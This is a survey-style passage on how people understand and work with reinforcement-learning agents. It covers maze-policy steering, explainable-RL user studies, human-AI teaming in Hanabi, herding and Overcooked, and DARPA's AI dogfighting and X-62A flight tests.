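In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment on a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top right corner. In tests with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

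The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square. They predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy using only three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps to it. What the mouse is after therefore depends on the maze.

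A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in those eleven with the ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's preferred move where the routes diverge changed in 40 percent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent, so the channels also carry a little other information.

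When Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and headed for the corresponding part of the maze. Places far from the mouse's usual route to the top right corner were harder to target. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better than changing one, but moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese that nobody has identified. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up study of a game with keys and locks, calls replication in other games and networks the most critical next step.

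### Can viewers identify a goal from an explanation?

Few users can edit a network, so they depend on the explanations that others provide. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether such explanations let people recognise what an agent is after. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They used Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Energy pills let the player eat the ghosts for a while. The researchers trained four agents with different rewards:

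- for eating dots
- for eating energy pills and ghosts
- for surviving
- for losing a life as quickly as possible

They recruited 100 people online. For each question, participants saw a game state with an explanation, picked one of the four goals and rated their confidence. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to identify the goal and how well they understood the explanation.

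| What participants saw | Correct | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants clearly did better than guessing for all four goals only when they watched the video. With the reward forecast, they identified the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5 percent of the time, because it was the only agent with negative rewards and they could recognize it by the minus signs. Their accuracy for the other three agents averaged about 30 percent. With the sentence naming the next action, participants identified the agent that tried to survive 46.5 percent of the time, but they chose "survive" for 36 percent of all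 questions of this kind, so part of that success came from a preference for the answer. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Participants may have assumed that the agent wanted whatever was bright on the map.

Participants' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones. With the next-action sentence, just 21 percent of "very confident" answers were right. With saliency maps, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and about 24 percent of those were right.

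Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between individual participants' accuracy and how easy they rated the explanations to use and understand. Participants rated the next-action sentence almost as easy as the video, but were right about half as often with it. They rated the reward forecast hardest, but their accuracy with it was the second highest. A developer who chose an explanation based on such ratings could therefore easily pick one that misleads people.

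The study has some weaknesses. It compared the explanations with guessing, but not with seeing the game state alone. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the agents occasionally pursued even their own goals badly.

The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent's behaviour in training. In CoinRun, such a clip would show an agent running right and reaching the coin, which fits both goals. Participants also had a list of four goals to choose from, whereas anyone watching CoinRun would have to think of "go right" themselves.

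### Breaking a value into its parts

An agent's value estimates can themselves serve as an explanation if researchers split them up. In reward decomposition, the designer sorts the rewards into types, and the agent learns a separate value for each type c. The value of action a in situation s is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose an agent in a war game can attack either of two enemy forts:

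| Expected reward from | Attack fort A | Attack fort B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging and destroying enemies | +130 | +110 |
| Damage to friends | −20 | −5 |
| Total | 110 | 105 |

The totals show that the agent slightly prefers fort A, but only the parts show that it does so despite expecting more harm to its friends. The agent uses exactly these numbers to choose, though they do not show how the network computed each one.

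Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such values, drawn as bars, on 124 people with no training in AI. All of them watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw the reward bars, and one saw both. After watching 14 decisions, the participants described how the agent chose its targets, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both the maps and the bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw just the game.

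The bars also showed that the agent wrongly expected heavy penalties for hitting its friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit friends, and its estimates still accounted for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Eight participants noticed the error, and all of them had seen the bars.

Participants also predicted each decision before they saw it, and extra explanations often didn't help. For three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw everything did worst and the group that saw only the game did best. When the agent made a choice that people found counterintuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere while a friend was in danger, no group did better than guessing. Seeing everything also took longer, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Iyer, Li and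 colleagues (2018) likewise found in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* that saliency maps were no better than plain screenshots at helping people predict a Pac-Man agent's behaviour.

### Brittle agents and false mental models

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI in which participants encountered bad agents as well as mistaken guesses about them. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, wanted to explain an agent that played the maze game Amidar. The agent seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, sometimes turning into a side path at the last moment. The researchers hoped for explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there".

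The explanations made no sense, and after much debugging Druce and colleagues began to suspect the agent. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even with no enemies left to avoid. It had memorised good moves for familiar screens. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what to do in a scene the script doesn't cover.

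The Amidar agent's failure is one of capability, whereas the CoinRun agents kept their skills. An observer who credits the Amidar agent with a plan to avoid enemies is wrong about what it can do, while one who thinks a CoinRun agent is trying to reach the coin is wrong about its goal. Both mistakes become visible only when someone changes the game.

The researchers' final study used a small battle in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Participants defended a base and could hand one of their two groups of soldiers to an AI. The researchers had built faults into the AI that made it play badly in about a third of the rounds. One version stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter and the number of soldiers was odd.

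The participants, who had 50 to 100 hours' experience of the game, quickly formed false ideas about the AI and held on to them. Some said it was scared of big enemies. One saw an elaborate tactic in what may have been a simple rule to attack the nearest enemy. Others rejected correct explanations because they thought no person would fail that way, and some refused to use the AI after a few bad rounds.

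Correcting these ideas took a guided tutorial, examples contrasting good play with bad, and explanations that participants read aloud and discussed. Participants then understood the AI better and scored higher with it. Some positioned their soldiers to lure enemies out of the quarter that triggered the fault. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations.

An earlier experiment with the Amidar agent was less encouraging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a test with 18 people, some of whom saw how far the current screen differed from the agent's training and how well the agent would cope with small changes. This group rated their acceptance of the system at 4.02 out of 5, compared with 2.67 in the group without explanations. But they were hardly better at predicting when the agent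 would do well, so the explanations did little to help them judge when to trust it. The abstract also reports a significant rise in trust, although the result (p = 0.058) narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Explanations for a particular task and user

One reply to these disappointing results is that the tests used explanations for a purpose they were not designed for. The saliency maps and next-action sentences in the study by Towers and colleagues concern a single move, so they unsurprisingly reveal little about a goal. Anderson and colleagues concluded that no one type of explanation suits every situation or every person. Druce and colleagues add that a good explanation depends on the user's training, the time available and how much the user needs to know. Their first *StarCraft II* study failed partly because the AI was too complex for a beginner to learn about in an hour.

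Some newer methods follow this advice. In a user study reported in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations built for specific questions, such as which tasks could happen next, led to significantly more correct answers than a baseline did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Soni that sorts users into types, learns which explanations work for each, and infers a new user's type while interacting with them. Another method in the survey lets users propose a plan in their own vocabulary, then tells them whether it would fail or just be less efficient than the agent's.

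The reply is convincing for identifying goals but less so for predicting the agent's next move. Prediction is closer to what saliency maps are for, and they still did not beat screenshots at it. Tailoring an explanation also requires knowing what the user needs to learn. The researchers in the *StarCraft II* study knew this because they had planted the faults themselves, so they could choose examples that showed them. For a CoinRun developer, the most useful explanation would be a clip of the agent running past a coin in the middle of a level, but nobody can make that clip without first thinking to move the coin.

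## Hanabi and herding: working with a trained teammate

A person who shares a task with an agent has to act on their interpretation of its goal, often within seconds, and the result depends on both of them, whereas someone who only watches a CoinRun agent loses nothing by misreading its goal. Researchers have studied teams of people and agents in the card game Hanabi, in a simulated cattle round-up and in Overcooked, a video game about cooking. In Hanabi and Overcooked, agents trained through self-play do very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. Newer training methods have improved how well people and agents play together, but people sometimes dislike an agent they score well with. Explanations given during the task have helped some users and slowed others down.

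### A hint with two meanings

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hints and gets one back for each discard. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit on a pile, and the game ends when all three lives are gone. The score is the number of cards on the piles, so the maximum is 25.

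Because hints are scarce, good players make each one convey more than its literal content. Someone who points out a single card early in the game usually means "play this". Agents trained through self-play also learn to give hints extra meaning, but that meaning need not match human conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to make its partner play the first card from the left, whatever its colour.

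Suppose the table is empty and a person holds, from left to right, a red 1, a blue 4, a green 3, a white 2 and a yellow 3. The agent hints "blue". A copy of the agent would take this as an instruction to play the leftmost card, the red 1, and would score a point. The person instead takes it as an instruction to play the second card, which the hint identifies as blue. Since only a 1 can be played, the person concludes that this card must be the blue 1 and plays it. It is the blue 4, so the team loses a life and one of its two blue 4s.

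The agent's reward doesn't favour one such code over another. There are ten possible hints (five colours and five ranks) and ten things a player can do with one of five cards (play or discard each). If every hint were always available, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match hints with instructions, and each would work equally well if both players used it. In a real game, players can hint only at colours and ranks that their partner holds, so fewer codes are possible, but still a great many. Chance events in training determine which code an agent learns, much as they determine which of several equally good routes an agent takes through a grid, but a code works only if the partner knows it too.

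A private convention can be simple. "Blue means play your first card" accurately describes what the agent does, and a person who was told this could use it at once. The agent's hints are still illegible, because nobody could infer their purpose from seeing one.

### Cross-play and Other-Play

Both players in self-play share the same private conventions, so their scores can't show whether they rely on them. Cross-play exposes these conventions by pairing agents that never trained together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. Each pair played 10,000 games.

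| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task, predicting whether each of the agent's own cards could be played or discarded, encouraged agents to rely on the literal content of hints. The four methods look almost identical if judged only by self-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to get its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

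Other-Play is a change to the training objective. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected return when policies π₁ and π₂ play together. Self-play looks for the pair that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 5! = 120 ways of swapping the colours.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point in training, but a separately trained partner picks the same lever only one time in nine, so the pair earns about 0.11 on average. Other-Play shuffles the nine identical levers between the two players during training, so choosing any of them earns about 0.11 on average, while the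 tenth earns 0.9 whenever both choose it. The agents therefore learn to choose the tenth lever.

Other-Play trains Hanabi agents by randomly shuffling the colours separately for each player. One player's "blue" hint may reach the other as "green", so a rule tied to blue works in only a fifth of games, and the agents learn not to use it. A convention that treats all colours alike still works. Hu and colleagues found one Other-Play agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

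The method also needs someone to supply the list of relabellings. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. They avoid the problem by training a sequence of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, scoring at most about 2.5 in cross-play. Cui and colleagues obtained competitive scores by training all the agents at the same time.

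An agent can do well in cross-play but poorly with people, because agents trained in nearly the same way can share habits that people don't have. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 percent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 percent for teams with the self-play agent. Yet the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

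### Twenty-nine players and two partners

Other-Play had improved the score. Siu, Peña and colleagues asked whether people would also like an Other-Play agent as a partner (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, 2021). They compared one with SmartBot, then the strongest Hanabi program with hand-written rules, and expected the learned agent to score higher and people to prefer it.

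Twenty-nine adults played a practice game and then three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers balanced the order across participants. After every game, the participants rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709). Participants did better in their second set of games than in their first, probably because they were learning. In the direct comparison, they favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and found it more reliable. They also thought it played better and understood the game better.

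Only the question about mental workload split them. Comments during the games suggest that a low workload sometimes meant a participant had given up on coordinating with the learned agent. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Siu and colleagues compared the 19 participants who rated their Hanabi experience above 5 out of 7 with the other ten. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experienced players rated the learned agent lower on five statements about teamwork, comfort, how well the team was playing, and how well player and agent understood each other's intentions. On four of the five, the groups differed by more than one standard deviation.

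Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. Experienced players also usually agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards, whereas Other-Play prepares an agent for partners who have agreed on nothing. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The researchers also point out that experience correlated significantly with score only in games with SmartBot, but this is weak support because the correlations for the two agents were close (0.25 and 0.19).

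High scores with the learned agent did not make people prefer it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with it, one of them twice, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 points with the learned agent, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. They may have judged their partner by how it felt to play with, or credited themselves for the good games. A player who can't tell why a game went well also has little reason to expect the next one to go well.

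### How much the Hanabi result proves

The study compared only one rule-based agent, SmartBot, with one learned agent, the Other-Play agent. The two differ in far more than whether a person wrote their rules, and another learned agent might have been easier to follow, or another rule-based one harder. The result is good evidence that people preferred SmartBot to this particular agent, but much weaker evidence about rule-based and learned partners in general.

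The lack of a significant difference in score also does not prove that the agents were equally good. In the test by Hu and colleagues, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If the spread was similar here and the games were independent, 87 games with each agent would be enough to estimate the difference only to within about 1.6 points either way. To show that two partners are equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then rule out anything larger.

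Participants rated their own experience, and most were experienced. The decks were random, although some decks are much harder than others. Three games is also little time to get to know a teammate. Regular partners might learn the agent's conventions and then think better of it.

### Herding cattle with three kinds of partner

A more controlled comparison would change only one part of the agent. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies...* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, November 2026) does this with a herding game. A participant and an artificial partner move around a walled field of 120 by 90 metres and drive three to five cows into a circle at its centre. Each cow stands still until a herder comes within 10 metres, then moves away.

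Every artificial partner used the same movement controller, based on how people steer. It heads for a point behind the chosen cow, then advances so that the cow retreats towards the circle. The partners differed only in how they chose the next cow:

- A hand-written rule, derived from watching people, picks the cow at the smallest angle from the herder as seen from the centre. If two cows are nearly in line with the centre, the herder goes for the farther one and collects the nearer one on the way back.
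- A self-play policy learned by herding alongside other learning agents. It earned a reward for each cow in the circle and lost reward when a cow escaped or time passed.
- A "human-sensitive" policy learned from the same reward, but its training partner followed the hand-written rule and so stood in for a person.

Sixty-two students took part, 22 with the rule-based partner and 20 with each of the other two. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues scored how closely each herder's choices of cow matched those of 21 people who had played the same rounds with human partners, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They used a similar score for how much of a herder's route passed through places where people usually went.

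| Overlap with human play | Rule's lead over the human-sensitive policy | Rule's lead over the self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, 3 cows | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Choices, 4 cows | not significant | 0.023 |
| Choices, 5 cows | 0.029 | 0.060 |
| Routes, all rounds | 0.069 | 0.118 |

The rule's lead is unsurprising because the rule came from human play. The comparison between the two learned policies is more informative because they had the same network design and the same reward. The policy that trained with a stand-in for a person chose more like people when there were five cows, and its routes were more typical overall. With three or four cows, the two policies' choices did not differ significantly.

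Participants behaved largely the same whichever partner they had. Their routes did not differ between the groups, nor did their choices with three or four cows. With five cows, people paired with the rule-based partner chose more typically than those paired with the human-sensitive one, by 0.052. People paired with the self-play policy, the least human-like of the three, did not differ significantly from either group. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues think people in the self-play group may have compensated for their partner's odd choices. They also suggest, more speculatively, that people with the human-sensitive partner may have deferred to it.

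The study measured likeness to human play. It did not ask participants whether they trusted or liked their partner, and it does not report which teams finished fastest. The Hanabi players liked one partner much better even though the scores were similar, so neither liking nor success can be inferred from how closely a partner's play resembles a human's.

### Overcooked: practising with the right partners

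Training an agent with a stand-in for a person has a longer history in Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple research version of this video game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. They can block each other, and in some kitchens neither can finish a soup alone.

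Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play works for competing against people but not for cooperating with them. An agent that has prepared for perfect play can only benefit from an opponent's mistakes, but a partner's mistakes can ruin its plan. In their competitive example, the agent picks a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if a human opponent replies badly. In a cooperative version, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner also chooses best, but they both get 1 if a human partner makes a mistake there.

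To prepare an agent for human partners, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then used RL to train an agent with this network as its partner. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with the imitation network scored significantly higher than the two trained only with other agents. It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

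The self-play agents' failures were often easy to describe. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction for a given part of the task, and they kept bumping into people coming the other way until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. People partly made up for this by learning where the agent would go and keeping out of its way.

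A human model covers only the habits in its data. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes pairing a person with one of Carroll and colleagues' published agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. When the person passed onions across the central counter, which saves walking, the agent stood still for about 80 percent of the remaining time and the team scored 0. When the person switched to walking in circles as the agent did, the team scored 40. This was a demonstration rather than an experiment, but it shows how narrow a range of partners the agent could work with.

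Fictitious Co-Play, a later method, needs no human data. It trains several self-play agents from different random seeds and keeps copies from early, middle and late in their training, so the partners vary in skill. A final agent then learns to play with all of them, but it can still ignore what a person is trying to do. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a human player collects only tomatoes for a tomato soup, but the agent adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

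Paleja and colleagues argue that such agents often score well by working alone. In a kitchen where mixed soups were worth more, two simple programs that shared ingredients scored 408, while two that worked separately scored 306. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored about 295 with its training partner, and people who played with it did not score far above 306. Paleja and colleagues suspect that training with many near-random partners taught the agent not to depend on anyone.

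Other researchers have varied the practice partners' conventions as well as their skill. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of this approach, called CoMeDi, with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. The average score with an expert human partner was 3.25, and CoMeDi was the only one of the four agents tested to beat it (p = 0.045). People can still be harder partners than other agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes agents trained with a variety of imperfect partners. In tests with 40 human players, teams that included a human generally scored lower than teams of two agents.

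In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang and colleagues first trained a group of self-play agents on computer-generated kitchens. They then trained a final agent with this group, and also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does.

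Seventy-three people played one game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens. The new agent had never encountered either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. Its teams still scored highest on average, and participants rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner. People can therefore like a trained partner that also scores well, which the Hanabi study alone might lead readers to doubt.

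The new agent's network also encodes its partner's ability. A linear probe on the network's embedding could classify an artificial partner as coming from early, middle or late in training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, the same probe's predictions correlated loosely with how much Overcooked experience the players reported.

The agent also behaves differently with weak and strong partners. In one situation, it is carrying an onion and can put it in the nearest pot, which holds one onion, or in a farther pot that needs only one more. With a strong partner, it tends to use the nearest pot, where the partner can add the last onion. With a weak partner, it tends to fill the farther pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. The researchers did not alter the network's estimate of the partner's skill to test whether the behaviour would change, as others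 did with the Sokoban network's plan, so the evidence shows only a correlation between the estimate and the behaviour.

### Explanations while the work goes on

Better training reduces how much people need to understand about their partner. The alternative is to explain what the partner is doing, but people then have to read or listen while they work. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) measured both the benefit and the burden of explanations in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. In Minecraft, a person built a house with a robot helper that fetched and crafted materials. The screen showed either no explanation, a short phrase about the helper's current decision, or the decision tree it was following, with the active branch highlighted.

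In the first experiment, 48 people only watched such games and answered questions whenever the video paused. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the helper's decisions, but only the tree made them better at predicting what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, once with each display. The researchers divided them by how fast they had built it alone. The 13 slower builders, called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. The 17 experts took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the screen included the helper's guesses about what they were doing.

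Viewers had predicted best with the tree, but it didn't speed up either group of builders. Paleja and colleagues think that for experts, the tree took more attention than the knowledge was worth, particularly since the helper was already designed to cooperate. Participants still rated the helper with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people's ratings didn't reliably show whether an explanation had helped them.

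The researchers had written the helper's policy by hand, so its tree described exactly how it decided. In their 2024 Overcooked study, Paleja and colleagues instead used RL to train policies in the form of decision trees. After pruning, each tree had only two or three end points, so a user could take in the whole policy at a glance. The 50 participants, ten per group, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. Those who studied the tree between rounds scored no better than those who worked with the same policy but did not see its tree.

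The obstacle here was the policy's mediocre play, not its opacity. People could read a short, accurate description of the policy, but understanding its weaknesses did not make it play better. Participants who could also edit the tree improved in the kitchen where teamwork was optional, and scored higher there than those who could only read it. In the other kitchen, the black-box agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play still beat every tree-based group. With groups of ten, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from reading the tree.

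More recently, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied a trained Overcooked agent that tells its human teammate what it is about to do. One part of the agent's policy chooses among 12 small jobs, such as fetching an onion, and another part carries out the chosen job. The agent announces its choices with messages like "Now I'll" followed by the name of the job. Of 38 participants, 14 received no messages, 14 saw them as text and 10 heard them spoken.

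Teams averaged 114 points with messages and 125 without, a difference that was not significant. Participants with messages improved faster from round to round, but not significantly so. Speech clearly affected how people felt about the agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their bond with it at 3.23 when it spoke, 4.26 when it sent text and 4.65 when it was silent.

The messages were accurate when the agent sent them, because they came directly from the choice that guided its actions. However, the agent chose again at every time step and could drop a job it had just announced. One participant noticed that it kept saying it would do one thing and then did another. Fernandes and Sardinha think people heard each announcement as a promise, and that speech made broken promises hard to miss. Some participants who received the messages as text hardly noticed them.

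A message that correctly describes a policy's current choice can therefore still mislead someone about its next move. Another approach is to predict the moves themselves. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes an Overcooked display that shows the agent's likely next steps as a trail of arrows. A player deciding which way to walk round a counter may find a reliable prediction more useful than an explanation. A separate model learns to predict these steps from recordings of the agent's play, so the method doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings. Fernandes and Sardinha cite this work as evidence that such predictions can improve coordination, although the model needs many recordings and has to be trained separately.

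## Fighter aircraft: when a pilot should rely on a learned policy

Since 2019, DARPA has been developing agents that fly a fighter in close combat while the pilot on board attends to the wider battle. An agent beat an expert pilot in a simulator in 2020, and later ones have flown real jets. A pilot who misjudges the agent flying the aircraft may die. Researchers can now measure how much pilots trust such an agent in flight, but it is harder to determine how much they should trust it.

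### Five fights in a simulator

A dogfight is a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. Eight teams entered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, held to find out whether agents could learn to win one, as preparation for a larger programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE). *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White et al., 2022) describes the simulator that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built around an open-source model of flight physics. The laboratory also supplied practice opponents, ranging from an aircraft that flew straight and level to a deep RL agent that learned through self-play.

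Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the final in August 2020 with an agent that had learned by trial and error. The agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the weapons instructor course, who wore a virtual reality headset. The agent won all five fights, which took place at different altitudes and started from positions that favoured neither side. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, Banger never fired a shot.

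Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, pilots are normally not allowed to face each other head-on or come within 500 feet. The rule prevents accidents and also reflects a danger in real combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. A policy learns to avoid such dangers only if the simulator reproduces them and the reward penalises them. According to GTRI, a Georgia Tech institute that had entered its own agent, the head-on shot is also difficult, and fighter pilots do not typically use it.

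The tactic was unusual, but by the time Banger flew it was easy to predict. Banger, who had watched the earlier rounds, tried to evade the attack. In the fifth fight, evading worked for the first few passes, but the agent still won.

The agent also had the advantage of perfect state information, meaning exact data about the fight at every moment, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Real pilots depend on eyesight and imperfect sensors. The organisers designed Banger's display to provide matching information, but Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) notes that they could only partly do so. Exact data matter a great deal for a head-on shot. At 3,000 feet, an aiming error of half a degree moves the shot about 26 feet to one side, which is enough to miss an F-16, whose wingtips are about 16 feet from its centre.

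The result is good evidence that an agent can out-aim an expert when it has exact data, but only weak evidence of how it would do in a fight with real sensors. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager, Dan Javorsek, also spoke of a "limited environment" and said the goal had been to earn fighter pilots' respect.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

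The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and run experimental software. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents flew it in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first real dogfight tests between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a person.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A during these fights and could disconnect the AI independently. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that they never had to. The ability to disconnect was there for safety, so this record does not measure how well the agents fought.

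The tests became more varied in 2026. In February, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reported that the aircraft had evaded a simulated incoming missile. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how, in April, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. The agent made 27 of these intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). These flights began to address the problem of perfect information, although intercepting a target is simpler than winning a dogfight. Parallel tests covered safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding operational limits set by its users.

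The work has also moved beyond a single aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a kit called VENOM, which lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Several F-16s now have the kit and will be used in a new programme on combat at longer range and with several aircraft. Pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor the agents. The general then in charge said that many hard questions about performance and trustworthiness remain.

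Javorsek, the former ACE manager, had asked for something like this fleet in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), a briefing for aviation regulators. The briefing compared air combat with self-driving cars. Car companies had driven hundreds of millions of miles over 20 years to get from driver assistance towards full autonomy, while the Air Force had one test aircraft and very few flight hours. Javorsek proposed turning whole squadrons into test aircraft and counting the flight hours between the times a pilot has to take over.

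The same briefing describes a trade-off between novelty and explainability. Hand-written rules are very predictable but produce nothing new, whereas a policy trained entirely by deep RL has high potential for novelty but is very hard to explain. Javorsek favours hybrids that combine learned networks with rules. Pilots might also accept these more easily, if they resemble the Hanabi players who preferred a rule-based teammate. Flight-test announcements usually use only the term "AI agents", which covers all of these designs.

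### Measuring trust in flight

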